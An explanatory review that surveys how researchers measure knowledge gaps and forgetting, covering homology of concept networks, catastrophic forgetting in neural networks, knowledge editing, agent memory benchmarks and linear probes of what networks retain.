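The question about the Boardwalk can illustrate the method. Suppose a learner knows that Oasis comes from Manchester, the Boardwalk was in Manchester, the Boardwalk put on live music, and Oasis played live music. These facts link Oasis, Manchester, the Boardwalk and live music in a ring, which has a hole because no link runs across it. If the learner finds out that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, the new link divides the ring into two triangles. The method treats any three concepts that all link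 to one another as a filled triangle, so the hole disappears.

Homology is the branch of mathematics that counts such holes. For four concepts that do not all link to one another,

holes = links − concepts + separate pieces − filled triangles.

The ring has 4 − 4 + 1 − 0 = 1 hole. With the diagonal, it has 5 − 4 + 1 − 2 = 0 holes. Persistent homology tracks this count as a network grows and records when each hole appears and closes. It can also count separate pieces of the network and hollow shells, such as the surface of an octahedron, whose triangular faces surround an empty space.

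A hole is only a rough guide to what the learner lacks. A link between Manchester and live music would fill this one just as well, so the method can't identify the missing fact. Many missing links produce no hole. A learner who knows only that Oasis comes from Manchester has no holes, but knows less than the learner with the ring. The links also have no direction, so the network can't represent a fact that a language model can recall in only one direction.

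### Vocabulary, textbooks, curiosity and science

*Knowledge gaps in the early growth of semantic networks* (Sizemore, Karuza and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to early vocabulary. The study used parents' reports of the words that 5,511 toddlers aged 16 to 30 months could say. It took 120 nouns from these reports and ordered them by the first month in which at least half the children could say each one. "Spoon" came at 19 months, for example, and "moose" at 28. Two words were linked if they shared a feature in descriptions collected from 725 adults. Each word entered the network with all its links to the words already there.

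Gaps opened as the network grew, and all but five had closed by the time it contained all 120 words. For example, "balloon", "bear", "cheese" and "banana" formed a ring around a gap, which closed when the network gained "bus", a word linked to all four.

Sizemore and colleagues compared this pattern with those in networks grown by artificial rules. When every possible link had the same chance of forming, hundreds of hollow shells appeared and never closed. The closest match came from a rule that gave each word its own fixed tendency to form links, but most gaps in those networks stayed open. The pattern of gaps hardly changed when the researchers kept the real links and shuffled the order of the words, but it broke down when they kept the order and rewired the links.

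This comparison suggests that the gaps depend more on how the words' meanings relate than on the order in which children learn the words. The five gaps left at the end cannot depend on the order, because any order leads to the same final network. The study also provides little evidence about what a particular child knows, because the order combines data from thousands of children and the links come from adults. If a toddler says "cheese" and "bus", the network links the two words because both things are yellow, whether or not the toddler has noticed. The study could not have detected forgetting, because no word leaves the network.

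Textbooks show the order in which concepts and the links between them appear. In *Architecture and evolution of semantic networks in mathematics texts*, Christianson, Blevins and Bassett (2019) studied ten linear algebra textbooks, with between 146 and 453 concepts each. They linked two concepts at the first sentence that mentioned both. Most of the gaps that formed in these networks closed before the end of the book.

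When the researchers instead gave each new concept all its eventual links to earlier concepts at once, almost no gaps appeared. The gaps in the real books therefore came from leaving some connections between familiar concepts until later. Adding the links in random order produced about ten times as many rings and hollow shells as the books had. In a version that also ordered the additions within each sentence, books with longer-lasting gaps had lower reader ratings, with correlations of −0.86 for separate pieces and −0.89 for hollow shells. But only seven books had enough ratings, and the main sentence-by-sentence version showed no significant correlation.

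In *Curiosity as filling, compressing, and reconfiguring knowledge networks*, Patankar, Zhou and colleagues (2022) asked whether curious people tend to fill gaps in their knowledge. They used the browsing records of 149 people who explored Wikipedia for 15 minutes a day over 21 days. They built a network for each person, with the visited pages as concepts and the hyperlinks between those pages as links. They also built networks for 30 subjects, such as calculus and linguistics, and ordered the concepts by the year they originated.

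Both kinds of network had fewer separate pieces and fewer rings than randomly rewired versions, which fits the theory that curiosity is a drive to fill gaps. But they had more hollow shells, which the theory does not explain, and the number of rings still rose as the networks grew. The networks are only indirect evidence of what people know, since a person may forget a page or never notice how it relates to another. A hyperlink counted as a connection even if the person had not clicked on it.

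In science, opening a gap can be an achievement. Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, analysed about 34 million papers published between 1900 and 2020. They linked two concepts at the first paper that combined them, and looked for papers whose new link completed a ring of concepts around a gap. One such paper was Leonard Adleman's 1994 demonstration that DNA molecules could solve a problem about finding routes through a network. Earlier work had already connected DNA computing to that problem through a chain of DNA sequencing, image processing and Boolean circuits, and Adleman's paper linked the two directly. Kedrick and colleagues date the closing of the gap to 1997, when another paper linked DNA computing to Boolean circuits. That link alone would still leave a ring of four concepts, so other links in the full network must have filled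 the rest.

Only 0.84% of papers opened gaps, but this was twice the share found when the concepts were shuffled among papers. The papers that opened gaps had 57% higher odds of being in the most cited 1% for their field and year than papers that made no new combination. They received about 6% fewer citations in the first five years but 31% more over twenty. The association with high citation also appeared in five other databases. It shows that a new gap can be a sign of learning rather than ignorance, but it does not prove that the gaps caused the later interest, since bold or unusual research might both open gaps and attract citations.

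### When links can disappear

In all four studies, the networks only grow. Kedrick and colleagues explicitly assume that once a paper has connected two concepts, the connection remains in the body of scientific knowledge. This is reasonable for published papers, which stay in the record even if nobody reads them, but not for a person or a neural network, because either can lose a link.

Once links can disappear, the number of holes no longer shows whether the learner has gained or lost knowledge. The Boardwalk ring alone demonstrates this.

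| Change | Knowledge | Holes before | Holes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the last side of the ring | Gained | 0 | 1 |
| Add the diagonal | Gained | 1 | 0 |
| Delete the diagonal | Lost | 0 | 1 |
| Delete a side of the ring without a diagonal | Lost | 1 | 0 |

Suppose one learner knows the four facts in the ring and has never heard about the first gig. Another learned all five facts and then forgot the one about the gig. Both now have the same four concepts and the same four links, so any measure of the final network gives the same result for both. If the first learner then forgets that the Boardwalk was in Manchester, its gap closes even though it now knows less.

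The usual method, as in the textbook study, adds each link at its first mention and keeps it from then on. Using it on the test results of a learner that forgets would produce a network of everything the learner had ever known, including what it had since forgotten. The link to the first gig would still be there after the learner had lost it, and the gap would seem closed.

To distinguish the two learners, a researcher needs a dated record of each one's links and a method that allows deletions. Carlsson and de Silva introduced such a method in *Zigzag Persistence* (2008). Ordinary persistent homology requires each network in the sequence to contain the one before. Zigzag persistence allows either of two neighbouring networks to contain the other, so links can disappear as well as appear. *Computing Zigzag Persistence on Graphs in Near-Linear Time* (2021) provides faster algorithms for networks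 that change in this way.

In *Temporal Network Analysis Using Zigzag Persistence*, Myers, Muñoz and colleagues (2022) applied the method to networks that change over time. One was the British railway network, where many rings of connections last through the day and disappear at night. They take snapshots of a network at successive times and insert, between each snapshot and the next, a combined network containing every link from either one. Going from a snapshot to the combined network can only add links, and going from there to the next snapshot can only remove them.

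Suppose a researcher takes three snapshots of each learner. The learner who never heard about the gig has the plain ring every time, so the method records one hole that lasts from time 1 to the end. The other learner has the ring at time 1, the ring with its diagonal at time 2, and the ring again at time 3. For this learner, the method records a hole that ends at 1.5 and another that begins at 3, so the two records differ even though the final networks are identical.

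The times also distinguish gained links from lost ones. Myers and colleagues date changes in the combined networks halfway between snapshots, so a hole ends at a half-step if a new link closed it and at a whole step if it lost one of its sides. If the first learner had lost a side of the ring between times 1 and 2, the hole would have ended at 2, not 1.5.

The method can record a ring that never existed at any one time, because a combined network can include sides that vanished before the others appeared. In Myers and colleagues' example, a ring of five points, the method records the loop twice, and the first time no single snapshot contains the whole loop. They also warn that the results can be counter-intuitive, since a small extra loop can cause the method to record one long-lasting hole as two shorter ones.

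The snapshots have a more basic limit because they depend on the learner's answers. Like an accuracy table, they cannot show whether a link is missing because the learner lost it, cannot access it, or had good reason to revise it. They also omit any link that the learner gains and loses between two tests. Experimenters who edit linked facts in a language model one after another know when they made each edit, but they still have to test for its side effects.

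*The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) looked for holes in the numerical representations of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, but did not track change over time. In samples of 1,000 sentences, it joined those closer than a chosen distance, then gradually increased the distance. The number of loops peaked at about 534, at a distance of 1.0. A hole here "persists" over a range of distances rather than a period of learning, so its lifespan does not show when the system acquired or lost anything. The paper presents the loops as a description, not as evidence of what causes forgetting.

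### A logic of knowledge and oblivion

In a network of concepts, each link is a separate item that a learner has or lacks. Liang and Wáng (2025), in *Epistemic Skills Reasoning about Knowledge and Oblivion*, instead describe gains and losses of knowledge in terms of the skills it depends on. Their work belongs to epistemic logic, the formal study of reasoning about knowledge, in which a person knows a statement if it is true in every situation the person cannot tell apart from the real one. Liang and Wáng add a set of skills that determines which situations the person can tell apart. A skill can be an ability or a source of information, such as access to an archive.

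In their example, the situations are the eight planets, and the skills are the abilities to tell a planet's size, its distance from the sun and whether it has a moon. They stipulate that Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn look beautiful and the others do not. A person who can tell only size and distance cannot distinguish Earth from Mercury, because both are small and near the sun. Mercury does not look beautiful, so this person does not know that Earth does. If the person also learns to detect moons, only Mars remains indistinguishable from Earth. Both look beautiful, so the person now knows that Earth does.

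Liang and Wáng call adding skills "upskilling" and removing them "downskilling". A statement is knowable if the person would know it after some upskilling, and forgettable if the person would not know it after some downskilling. Losing one skill can remove many pieces of knowledge at once. A person who can no longer detect moons may lose every conclusion that depended on detecting them, much as a network with a damaged representation can fail on many questions.

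Unlike further training in a neural network, upskilling in this logic never removes knowledge of a plain fact about the world, because an extra skill can only reduce the number of situations a person confuses. In the two-fact learner, learning B damaged A. The closest the logic comes to such a loss is "reskilling", which replaces one set of skills with another. Suppose someone who can tell distance and moons changes to telling size and distance. Before the change, they know that Earth looks beautiful but not that Jupiter does, because they cannot tell Jupiter from Uranus. Afterwards, they know that Jupiter looks beautiful, since they now confuse it only with Saturn, but they no longer know that Earth does.

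The logic can describe each of these changes, but its model contains only the skills that a person has now. Someone who could never detect moons and someone who has lost that ability have the same skills if both can tell size and distance. For both, it is knowable that Earth looks beautiful, but neither knows it. To state that one of them used to know it, the logic would need a sequence of dated models, just as the ring needed snapshots.

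## Accuracy tests over a sequence of tasks

Researchers track what a learner knows over time mainly by repeating accuracy tests as it moves from one task to the next. Psychologists ran the first such tests on neural networks to find out whether these networks could serve as models of human memory.

### Sums, word pairs and recognition

Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the effects of many small weight changes on earlier tasks might largely cancel out, which would leave only mild forgetting. According to van de Ven and colleagues, McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) were the first to show that these effects do not largely cancel out.

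McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the 17 sums of two single digits that include a 1, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 sums that include a 2. After one round, the network could no longer answer the first set properly. Its output for a sum was often closer to the pattern for a wrong number than for the right one. Its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 also got worse at first, even though these sums belong to both sets.

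McCloskey and Cohen's other experiment allowed a comparison with people. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood had taught people to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then to pair the same syllables with new adjectives. People forgot the old pairs gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave their network similar lists, with an extra input to indicate which list it should answer from. After as much training on the new list as it took people to forget about half of the old pairs, the network recalled almost none. When asked for an old adjective, it tended to produce something like the new one. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) contrasts the network's sudden loss with people's gradual forgetting.

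The network easily learned both lists when it trained on them together, so it had enough capacity. McCloskey and Cohen also tried more units, different step sizes, extra training on the old list and freezing some weights, but none of these changes solved the problem.

Ratcliff studied recognition in networks trained to reproduce patterns. He treated a close match between input and output as a sign that the network had been trained on the pattern before. A single round of training on new patterns caused a large loss of old ones, in small and large networks alike. Patterns learned in groups were retained better than patterns learned one at a time, but the loss was still large.

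Ratcliff also found that the networks became worse at telling studied patterns from new ones as they learned more, whereas people become better at it. A network can learn to copy any pattern, including ones it has never seen. It would then do well on a test of only old patterns, even though it could no longer tell them from new ones.

### Four ways to protect old knowledge

With replay, the program minimises

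total loss = loss on new examples + loss on old examples.

The old examples can come from storage or from a second network that generates imitations of them. Good generators are hard to train, especially if they also have to learn in sequence. Van de Ven and colleagues note that keeping an ability usually takes less training than acquiring it, so a few old examples can be enough.

Penalties on changing important weights work without old examples. The best-known method is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

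total loss = loss on new task + (λ/2) × sum over all weights of F × (w − w\*)².

Here w\* is the value of a weight at the end of the old task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and F is the weight's estimated importance, given by its Fisher information. This measures how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the probabilities the network gives its answers. If the network fits the old task well, F is close to the curvature of the old loss along that weight. The penalty therefore estimates the curvature term, ½ Δ·HΔ, but it usually leaves out the entries of H that describe how two weights act together.

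The two-fact learner shows when this omission matters. If it learns A first, the curvature is 1 along the first weight and 0 along the second, and the penalty omits nothing. It holds the first weight at 1 and leaves the second free, so training on B produces the weights (1, −2), which give the correct answer for both facts.

If the learner starts with B, it reaches the weights (−0.6, −0.8). The curvature of B's loss is 0.36 along the first weight and 0.64 along the second, and the penalty leaves out an entry of 0.48 that links the two. Without that entry, the penalty doesn't account for how lowering the second weight could make up for raising the first, so the learner can't fit both facts.

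| Strength of penalty, λ | Answer to B (correct: −1) | Answer to A (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on A | −1.00 | −0.60 |
| 0 | −0.04 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.29 | 0.58 |
| 10 | −0.79 | −0.25 |
| 100 | −0.97 | −0.56 |

With the full curvature, H, the learner would again reach (1, −2) at any strength above zero. H has one entry for every pair of weights, so it is too big to use in large networks, although some methods keep a smaller approximation.

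Distillation protects the network's answers rather than its weights. The training program keeps a copy of the old network, gives the old and new networks the same inputs, and penalises differences between their answers. A version called "learning without forgetting" uses the new task's inputs. Van de Ven and colleagues report that it tends to work well if the tasks have similar inputs, such as ordinary photographs, but the new inputs may not bring out what the network learned from the old task. If the program uses old inputs instead, distillation becomes a kind of replay in which the old network supplies the labels, including any wrong ones.

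The last family gives each task its own part of the network, such as a separate readout, or a whole network of its own. Entirely separate networks prevent forgetting, but each question has to be matched to its task, the system grows with every task, and learning one task can't help with another. Avoiding forgetting is therefore easy if the tester names the task, and van de Ven and colleagues argue that the real challenge in that setting is to do better than a set of separate networks.

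For the digit network in the comparison of three settings, elastic weight consolidation has to store at least two numbers for each of the 478,000 weights, or about 956,000 in all. The 1,000 images stored for replay contain 784,000 brightness values. Replay therefore needed slightly less storage, and it gave much better results when the network had to choose among all ten digits.

Replay takes more computing time because the network keeps training on old material. Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, calculated the increase for a long sequence of image tasks, each with 10 of 100 classes. Replaying every class seen so far would have increased computation by 873%. They replayed only the classes that came up about once every 10 to 100 tasks, reasoning that the network retained more frequent classes anyway. This increased computation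 by 21%, and over ten runs it gave better average accuracy than replaying randomly chosen classes with the same amount of computation.

### Failing to learn

When λ is 100, the two-fact learner forgets almost nothing about B but learns almost nothing about A. Judged by forgetting alone, this would be the best result in the table. Measuring intransigence, which is how far the learner falls short of a reference model just after learning, would show that it failed to learn A.

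A network can also become worse at learning even when nothing protects its old knowledge. This is called loss of plasticity, and the main evidence for it comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained networks on a long series of tasks. Each task was to tell apart two kinds of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They chose the pairs at random, so later tasks were no harder on average. They tested each network only on the current task, so forgetting could not directly lower the score. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network.

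Units that stop responding are part of the explanation. If a unit's weighted sum becomes negative for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Its gradient is then also zero, so training can no longer change it. Dohare and colleagues found that as plasticity declined, these dead units accumulated, the weights grew large, and the remaining units became less varied.

Continual backpropagation regularly gives new random weights to a small fraction of the units that contribute least. In experiments, this preserved the network's ability to learn. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights slightly during training, also helped. But neither result shows that a network keeps its old knowledge. A unit that contributes little to the current task may have been important for an earlier one, and replacing its weights would erase whatever it stored.

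It is unclear how general the problem is. Some researchers attribute it to the abrupt changes between artificial tasks and expect less of it when conditions change gradually. But continual backpropagation and two related methods did not perform strongly either in a test environment based on the online game Agar.io, where conditions change constantly.

Loss of plasticity can make the cause of a wrong answer hard to identify. The network was trained on the material but never learned it because of what it had learned before. A new network of the same design might have learned it easily.

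### Drops that reverse

Accuracy tables usually have one row for the end of each task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2023), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, instead tested networks throughout training. They found that performance on old tasks often drops sharply when a new task begins and then recovers, even in networks trained with replay or other methods to reduce forgetting. They named this drop the stability gap.

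The two-fact learner has such a gap. Suppose it has learned A and now trains on B with A replayed at every step, using a step size of 0.1. The loss on A starts at its minimum, so the replayed example has zero gradient and does not protect A in the first step. Replay begins to pull A's answer back only after it has moved. The answer to A falls from 1 to 0.61 after 11 steps and returns to 0.99 after about 110. A test at the end of training would show almost no forgetting.

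Elastic weight consolidation produces exactly the same dip here if λ is 1, because the penalty then equals the loss on A. The recovery looks like spurious forgetting, but replay also retrains the network on A. This recovery is therefore weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than the one Palit and colleagues observed, which happened without retraining on the old facts.

Old tasks may also return, as they do for a robot that works in the same building every day. Lesort and colleagues studied a network that learned to sort photographs into five classes and then trained on other classes with the pixels rearranged. When tested directly, it seemed to forget the first task completely whenever it trained on the others, even if the first task returned every fifth time. They then retrained copies of the network on the first task for one pass before testing them. The copies' accuracy declined only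 slowly as the network trained on other tasks, and tended to rise over time if the first task kept returning.

With enough repetition, the improvement also appears in ordinary accuracy. Lesort and colleagues built sequences of 500 or 1,000 tasks, each with a few classes drawn at random, and tested the network on all classes. Over the first few tasks on handwritten digits, accuracy depended only on the current task, as in the usual experiments. Later it rose, and with most training methods it approached that of a network trained on everything at once. Leaving the readout weights of absent classes unchanged helped, which suggests that training on the current classes had damaged the readout for the others.

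How much a network learns about a class over the sequence depends on how often the class returns. In one experiment with 100 classes, networks of the standard width reached 41% on classes that appeared at least once every 10 tasks, 15% on those that appeared once every 10 to 100, and almost nothing on rarer ones. Making the networks 16 times wider raised the 15% to 32% and the other scores by less than 5 points. However, the network trains on a class again each time it returns, so a high score for a frequent class may mean that the network retains it well, relearns it quickly or has seen it recently.

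### Facts revised one after another

Language models allow a stricter test, because researchers can change one fact at a time. Knowledge editing calculates a change to some of the model's weights that should make it give a new answer to a particular question. *ForgetBench* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made up to 500 edits in sequence and, after every ten, tested all the edits made so far. In the simpler of its two tests, each edit changed one fact about an invented person, such as their age from 79 to 22.

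The experiments tested four editing methods on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. In the table below, "Success" is accuracy on the newest edit at each test, so each figure is based on only 50 edits. "Retention" is accuracy on earlier edits. "Consistency" is the share of correct answers that are still correct at the next test. The last column shows how accuracy changes when the question is reworded.

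| Model and method | Success | Retention | Consistency | Change when reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, MEMIT | 0.20 | 0.059 | 0.986 | −0.042 |
| Llama-3, AlphaEdit | 0.56 | 0.275 | 0.868 | −0.053 |
| Llama-3.1, AlphaEdit | 0.98 | 0.733 | 0.717 | −0.161 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AlphaEdit | 1.00 | 0.979 | 0.962 | −0.930 |

MEMIT has the highest consistency in the table, although the model learned only a fifth of the new edits and retained few of the earlier ones. Consistency is high because the model had little accuracy to lose. Rewording also has little effect, because accuracy that starts near zero can hardly fall.

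AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that should leave other knowledge intact. On DeepSeek-R1 it produced almost perfect retention, but the model answered at most 7% of the reworded questions correctly. The model had learned to respond to a particular string of words, and it is doubtful that this amounts to knowing someone's age. Forgetting can't explain the low score on reworded questions, because the original and reworded questions test the same edits.

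The other test used multiple-choice questions about relationships among simulated users of a social network. The penalty for rewording on DeepSeek-R1 shrank to −0.327, and retention with another method, UltraEdit, rose from 0.032 to 0.557 on Llama-3. Gu and colleagues suggest that connected facts give the model more routes to an answer. The switch to multiple choice is another possible reason. Their example question has four options, so guessing would score 0.25, and one method's retention on Llama-3 was barely higher, at 0.276. Accuracy on some models rose as the edits aged, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often the models guessed correctly.

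### Agents that keep notes

Many current systems avoid changing the model's weights. An agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step, can instead write notes about its experience and search them later. Because the weights stay the same, new experience can't overwrite what the model learned in training. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that such a memory can support continual learning without constantly changing the weights.

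Notes can still fail if the agent deletes them or rewrites them badly. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) identifies repeated rewriting as a source of errors. Even when a note is unchanged, the search may return something else. This was the main cause of loss in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026).

An agent worked through 200 practice problems in one task, then 200 in another, and was tested on 100 further problems from each. In one pair of tasks, set in a simple simulated world, the agent first learned to reach objects, pick them up and open doors, and then learned to find objects. It stored its notes either in one bundle per problem or separately. In a third arrangement, it stored them separately and searched them again every few steps.

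| Notes | Old task, just after learning it | Old task, after the new one | New task, learned alone | New task, after the old one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled | 65.5% | 65.5% | 46.0% | 55.0% |
| Separate | 75.5% | 65.5% | 32.0% | 47.0% |
| Separate, repeated searches | 70.0% | 73.0% | 48.0% | 45.5% |

With separate notes, accuracy on the old task fell by 10 points. The new task had filled the memory with nearly identical advice about searching a grid, and questions about the old task brought up this advice instead of the older notes. The older notes were still in the memory, so in Tulving and Pearlstone's terms they were available but no longer accessible.

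The differences between columns can mislead here too. Bundled notes caused no forgetting, but the agent ended at the same 65.5% as with separate notes because its accuracy had been lower to begin with. Without any memory, it scored 70% on the old task and 49% on the new one. Separate notes had the largest benefit for the new task, 15 points, but this only brought the agent back to about the accuracy it had without notes. Each figure averages two runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

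Irrelevant notes can harm an agent's performance. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) found that a rule for repairing answers improved performance when the agent retrieved it only for the task it came from, but reduced it when the agent retrieved the rule for every task. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, also found cases where memory made agents worse. They compared sequences designed so that later tasks could reuse earlier solutions with sequences that were not designed this way. The other sequences hardly distinguished good memory systems from bad ones, because an agent gains little from remembering everything if none of it is useful.

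To avoid crediting a model with learning when it was already good at the task, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) runs each agent twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every problem. The gain is the difference between the two scores as a share of the possible improvement. If an agent scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, the gain is 15 out of a possible 60, or 25%.

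The benchmark covers six fields, and its tasks differ in whether it helps to keep old information. In one, the agent monitors radio transmitters and has to remember them even though they can fall silent for long periods. In another, it answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables change names halfway through. After the change, an agent that retains the old names perfectly will do worse than one that drops them. Asawa and colleagues often saw agents hold on to early mistakes despite feedback pointing them out.

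The largest gain, 25.4%, came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of its work in its prompt and no special memory system. ACE, an elaborate system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost about twice as much to run. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simple history works better than dedicated memory. Their results support this for some memory systems, but with GPT-5.4 a system called Mem0 gained 20.2%, about the same as the 20.1% from full history, at the same cost. The models date from December 2025 to April 2026, and the sequences are short enough for a full history to be practical.

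Asawa and colleagues also measured stability, which they define as the gain on the first problem after each change of conditions, before the agent had any feedback on the new ones. Stability was close to zero for ACE and for GPT-5.4 with its full history, which they attribute to loss of information. It could equally mean that the agent had never learned anything general enough to carry over. A full history still contains everything that fits in the prompt, so for GPT-5.4 "loss" would have to mean that the model failed to use information still in its prompt.

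### How much forgetting matters

Researchers disagree about whether forgetting is still a serious obstacle. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error and one of Dohare's co-authors, founded a company with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. In the overview of Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The published experiments on that method support a narrower claim, because they measured how well networks learned new tasks, not how well they remembered old ones.

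*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the field concentrated on the wrong problems. For decades, researchers trained small networks from random weights on many unrelated tasks. Large networks already trained on a lot of data forget much less. The essay points out that developers train language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage destroyed the results of the one before. It argues that the harder problem is making learning cumulative, so that knowing a hundred mathematical concepts makes the next one easier to learn.

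Lesort and colleagues' results with wider networks are consistent with the claim about size. The argument from training stages is good evidence that broad abilities survive, because developers test for those and would notice if they disappeared. It is weaker evidence about rare facts, which could disappear without affecting any standard test. ForgetBench shows that models with billions of weights can still lose individual facts quickly under editing, although editing changes weights differently than ordinary training does. According to the essay itself, size and prior training have reduced forgetting but not eliminated it.

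Written notes might make the dispute less important, but there is little direct evidence on whether they work better than changing the weights. According to *Continual-ARC* (2026), nobody had yet compared the two methods on tasks that keep returning.

### What the scores leave open

Even frequent tests can't show what remains in a learner that scores zero. In Lesort and colleagues' experiment, networks failed the direct test whether or not they had revisited the first task, and only retraining revealed a difference. McCloskey and Cohen's network might likewise have kept part of what it knew about 1 + 1 even as training on the twos pushed its output towards other numbers.

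When an agent keeps notes, it is easy to check whether the knowledge is still stored. Hu and colleagues could open the memory, find the old notes and see which ones the search had returned instead. A tester could also put the right note into the prompt, and if the agent still failed, the search would not be the only problem. Knowledge in a network's weights isn't stored as readable text, so researchers have to infer it from the network's internal activity.

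## Reading what remains inside a network

Researchers usually test what a network retains by freezing it and training a new readout, called a linear probe, on its representations. The probe shows whether those representations still separate the old classes, even if the network's own readout now gives the wrong labels.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose that the digit network described earlier has trained on all five pairs of digits and now fails on 0s and 1s. A researcher can probe it in four steps:

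1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Feed the network labelled images of 0s and 1s, and record the 400 numbers that reach the last layer for each image.
3. Train a new readout to predict the labels from these numbers.
4. Test the new readout on other images.

For each class, the new readout computes

score = w·h + b,

where h is the representation, w is a list of 400 weights and b is one more adjustable number. With two classes the probe has only 802 adjustable numbers. Because it can only multiply and add, it can separate two classes perfectly only if they lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary.

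In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many points without disturbing what they measure. They attached probes throughout ResNet-50, a deep network trained to classify photographs. The probes' error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

Deeper layers put information about the photograph in a form that is easier to read, but they cannot add to it, because each block can only work with what the previous one passes on. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same image file printed as computer code. The code contains all the information in the photograph, but only someone shown the photograph would recognize the lion in time to run. A probe likewise measures how easily something can be read from a representation, not how much information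 the representation contains.

A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio probed a digit-recognition network before training, when its weights were random. The probe's error was 8% at the start of the network and fell to 2% in later layers. Random layers can turn an image into more convenient features, and the probe then learns the digits from its own labelled examples. High probe accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a network remembers a task.

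### Representations that outlast the answers

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, used probes to argue that accuracy tests exaggerate forgetting. For example, shuffling the features that lead into a network's readout would ruin the network's accuracy without destroying any information. They therefore measured "representation forgetting", which is how much a probe's accuracy drops when the network learns new tasks.

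One experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, split into ten tasks of ten classes. The network had a separate readout for each task, so guessing would score 10%. The table shows results for the first task.

| Training method | Accuracy just after learning | Accuracy after all ten tasks | Probe accuracy after all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
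| Learning without forgetting | 82.1% | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 82.4% | 61.3% | 76.0% |

Replay is about 40 points better than no protection when measured by the network's answers, but only 11 points better when measured by the probe. Making the unprotected network four times wider raised its final accuracy only from 20.8% to 21.2%, but it raised the probe's accuracy to 70.5%. Davari and colleagues conclude that in many standard experiments, representations "undergo minimal forgetting, without losing critical task information".

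They also probed a network block by block in a simpler experiment with two tasks of five classes. After the network trained on the second task, its accuracy on the first fell from about 85% to 64%. The accuracy of the probe on the last block fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%, and probes on the first two blocks improved by about a point. Earlier researchers had compared representations before and after the second task using a similarity score in which 1 means no change. In the last block, the score was 0.22. The representation had changed a great deal but still separated the old classes well, so a large change in a representation is weak evidence that the network has lost information.

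A less prominent result shows that not all of the probe's accuracy reflects memory. When the network learned from a continuous stream of examples, its accuracy on the first task was only 18.6% just after learning it, but a probe reached 39.8% after all ten tasks. The network's readout may never have made full use of its features, or the later tasks may have improved those features. The probe also trained on the first task's images and may have learned from them more thoroughly than the network had.

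### A first task that fell to zero

Trivedi and Melwani go further than Davari and colleagues and argue that catastrophic forgetting is primarily a failure of access rather than erasure. In their experiment, where accuracy on the first of ten tasks fell from 0.548 to 0.000, a new readout recovered 0.415, or 75.7% of the original. The network was ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and each task had ten CIFAR-100 classes. In a separate test, a probe on the last block scored 0.616 just after the first task and 0.468 at the end, so it kept 76% of its accuracy. They define

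accessibility gap = probe accuracy − network's own accuracy,

which here is 0.468 − 0.000 = 0.468.

Another of their tables gives the original accuracy on the first task as 0.630 rather than 0.548, and they do not explain the difference. The new readout recovered 66% when measured against the higher figure.

Trivedi and Melwani say three independent sources of evidence support their case: saved copies of the network, the probe and the replaced readout. The saved copies kept exactly the accuracy they had when they were made, but they would have done so even if someone had erased every weight in the later network, so they are not evidence about what that network stores. The probe and the replaced readout are essentially the same test, since each is a new linear readout trained on the frozen network with labelled images from the first task. Their scores still differ by 0.053, which suggests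 that the result depends partly on how the new readout is trained.

The fall to 0.000 is also less informative than it looks. Random guessing among the ten classes would get about 100 of the 1,000 test images right, so a network that gets none right must be systematically picking other classes. This is probably because it has a single readout for all 100 classes. During later tasks, an old class is never the correct answer, so training keeps lowering its score. Eventually the readout stops predicting old classes, however well the representation separates them. In Davari and colleagues' experiment, where each task had its own readout, the unprotected network still scored twice as high as chance.

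If the old readout never chooses an old class, the accessibility gap is misleadingly large. The old readout scores 0, while a new readout that guessed at random among the ten old classes would score 0.10, producing a gap of 0.10 even if no knowledge remained. A fairer baseline would be the old readout's accuracy when limited to those ten classes, but Trivedi and Melwani do not report this.

Their results for each block raise a further doubt about how much of the probe's accuracy comes from memory.

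| Position of probe | Just after the first task | After all ten tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 0.645 | 0.667 | 103% |
| Block 2 | 0.640 | 0.663 | 104% |
| Block 3 | 0.605 | 0.603 | 100% |
| Block 4 | 0.616 | 0.468 | 76% |

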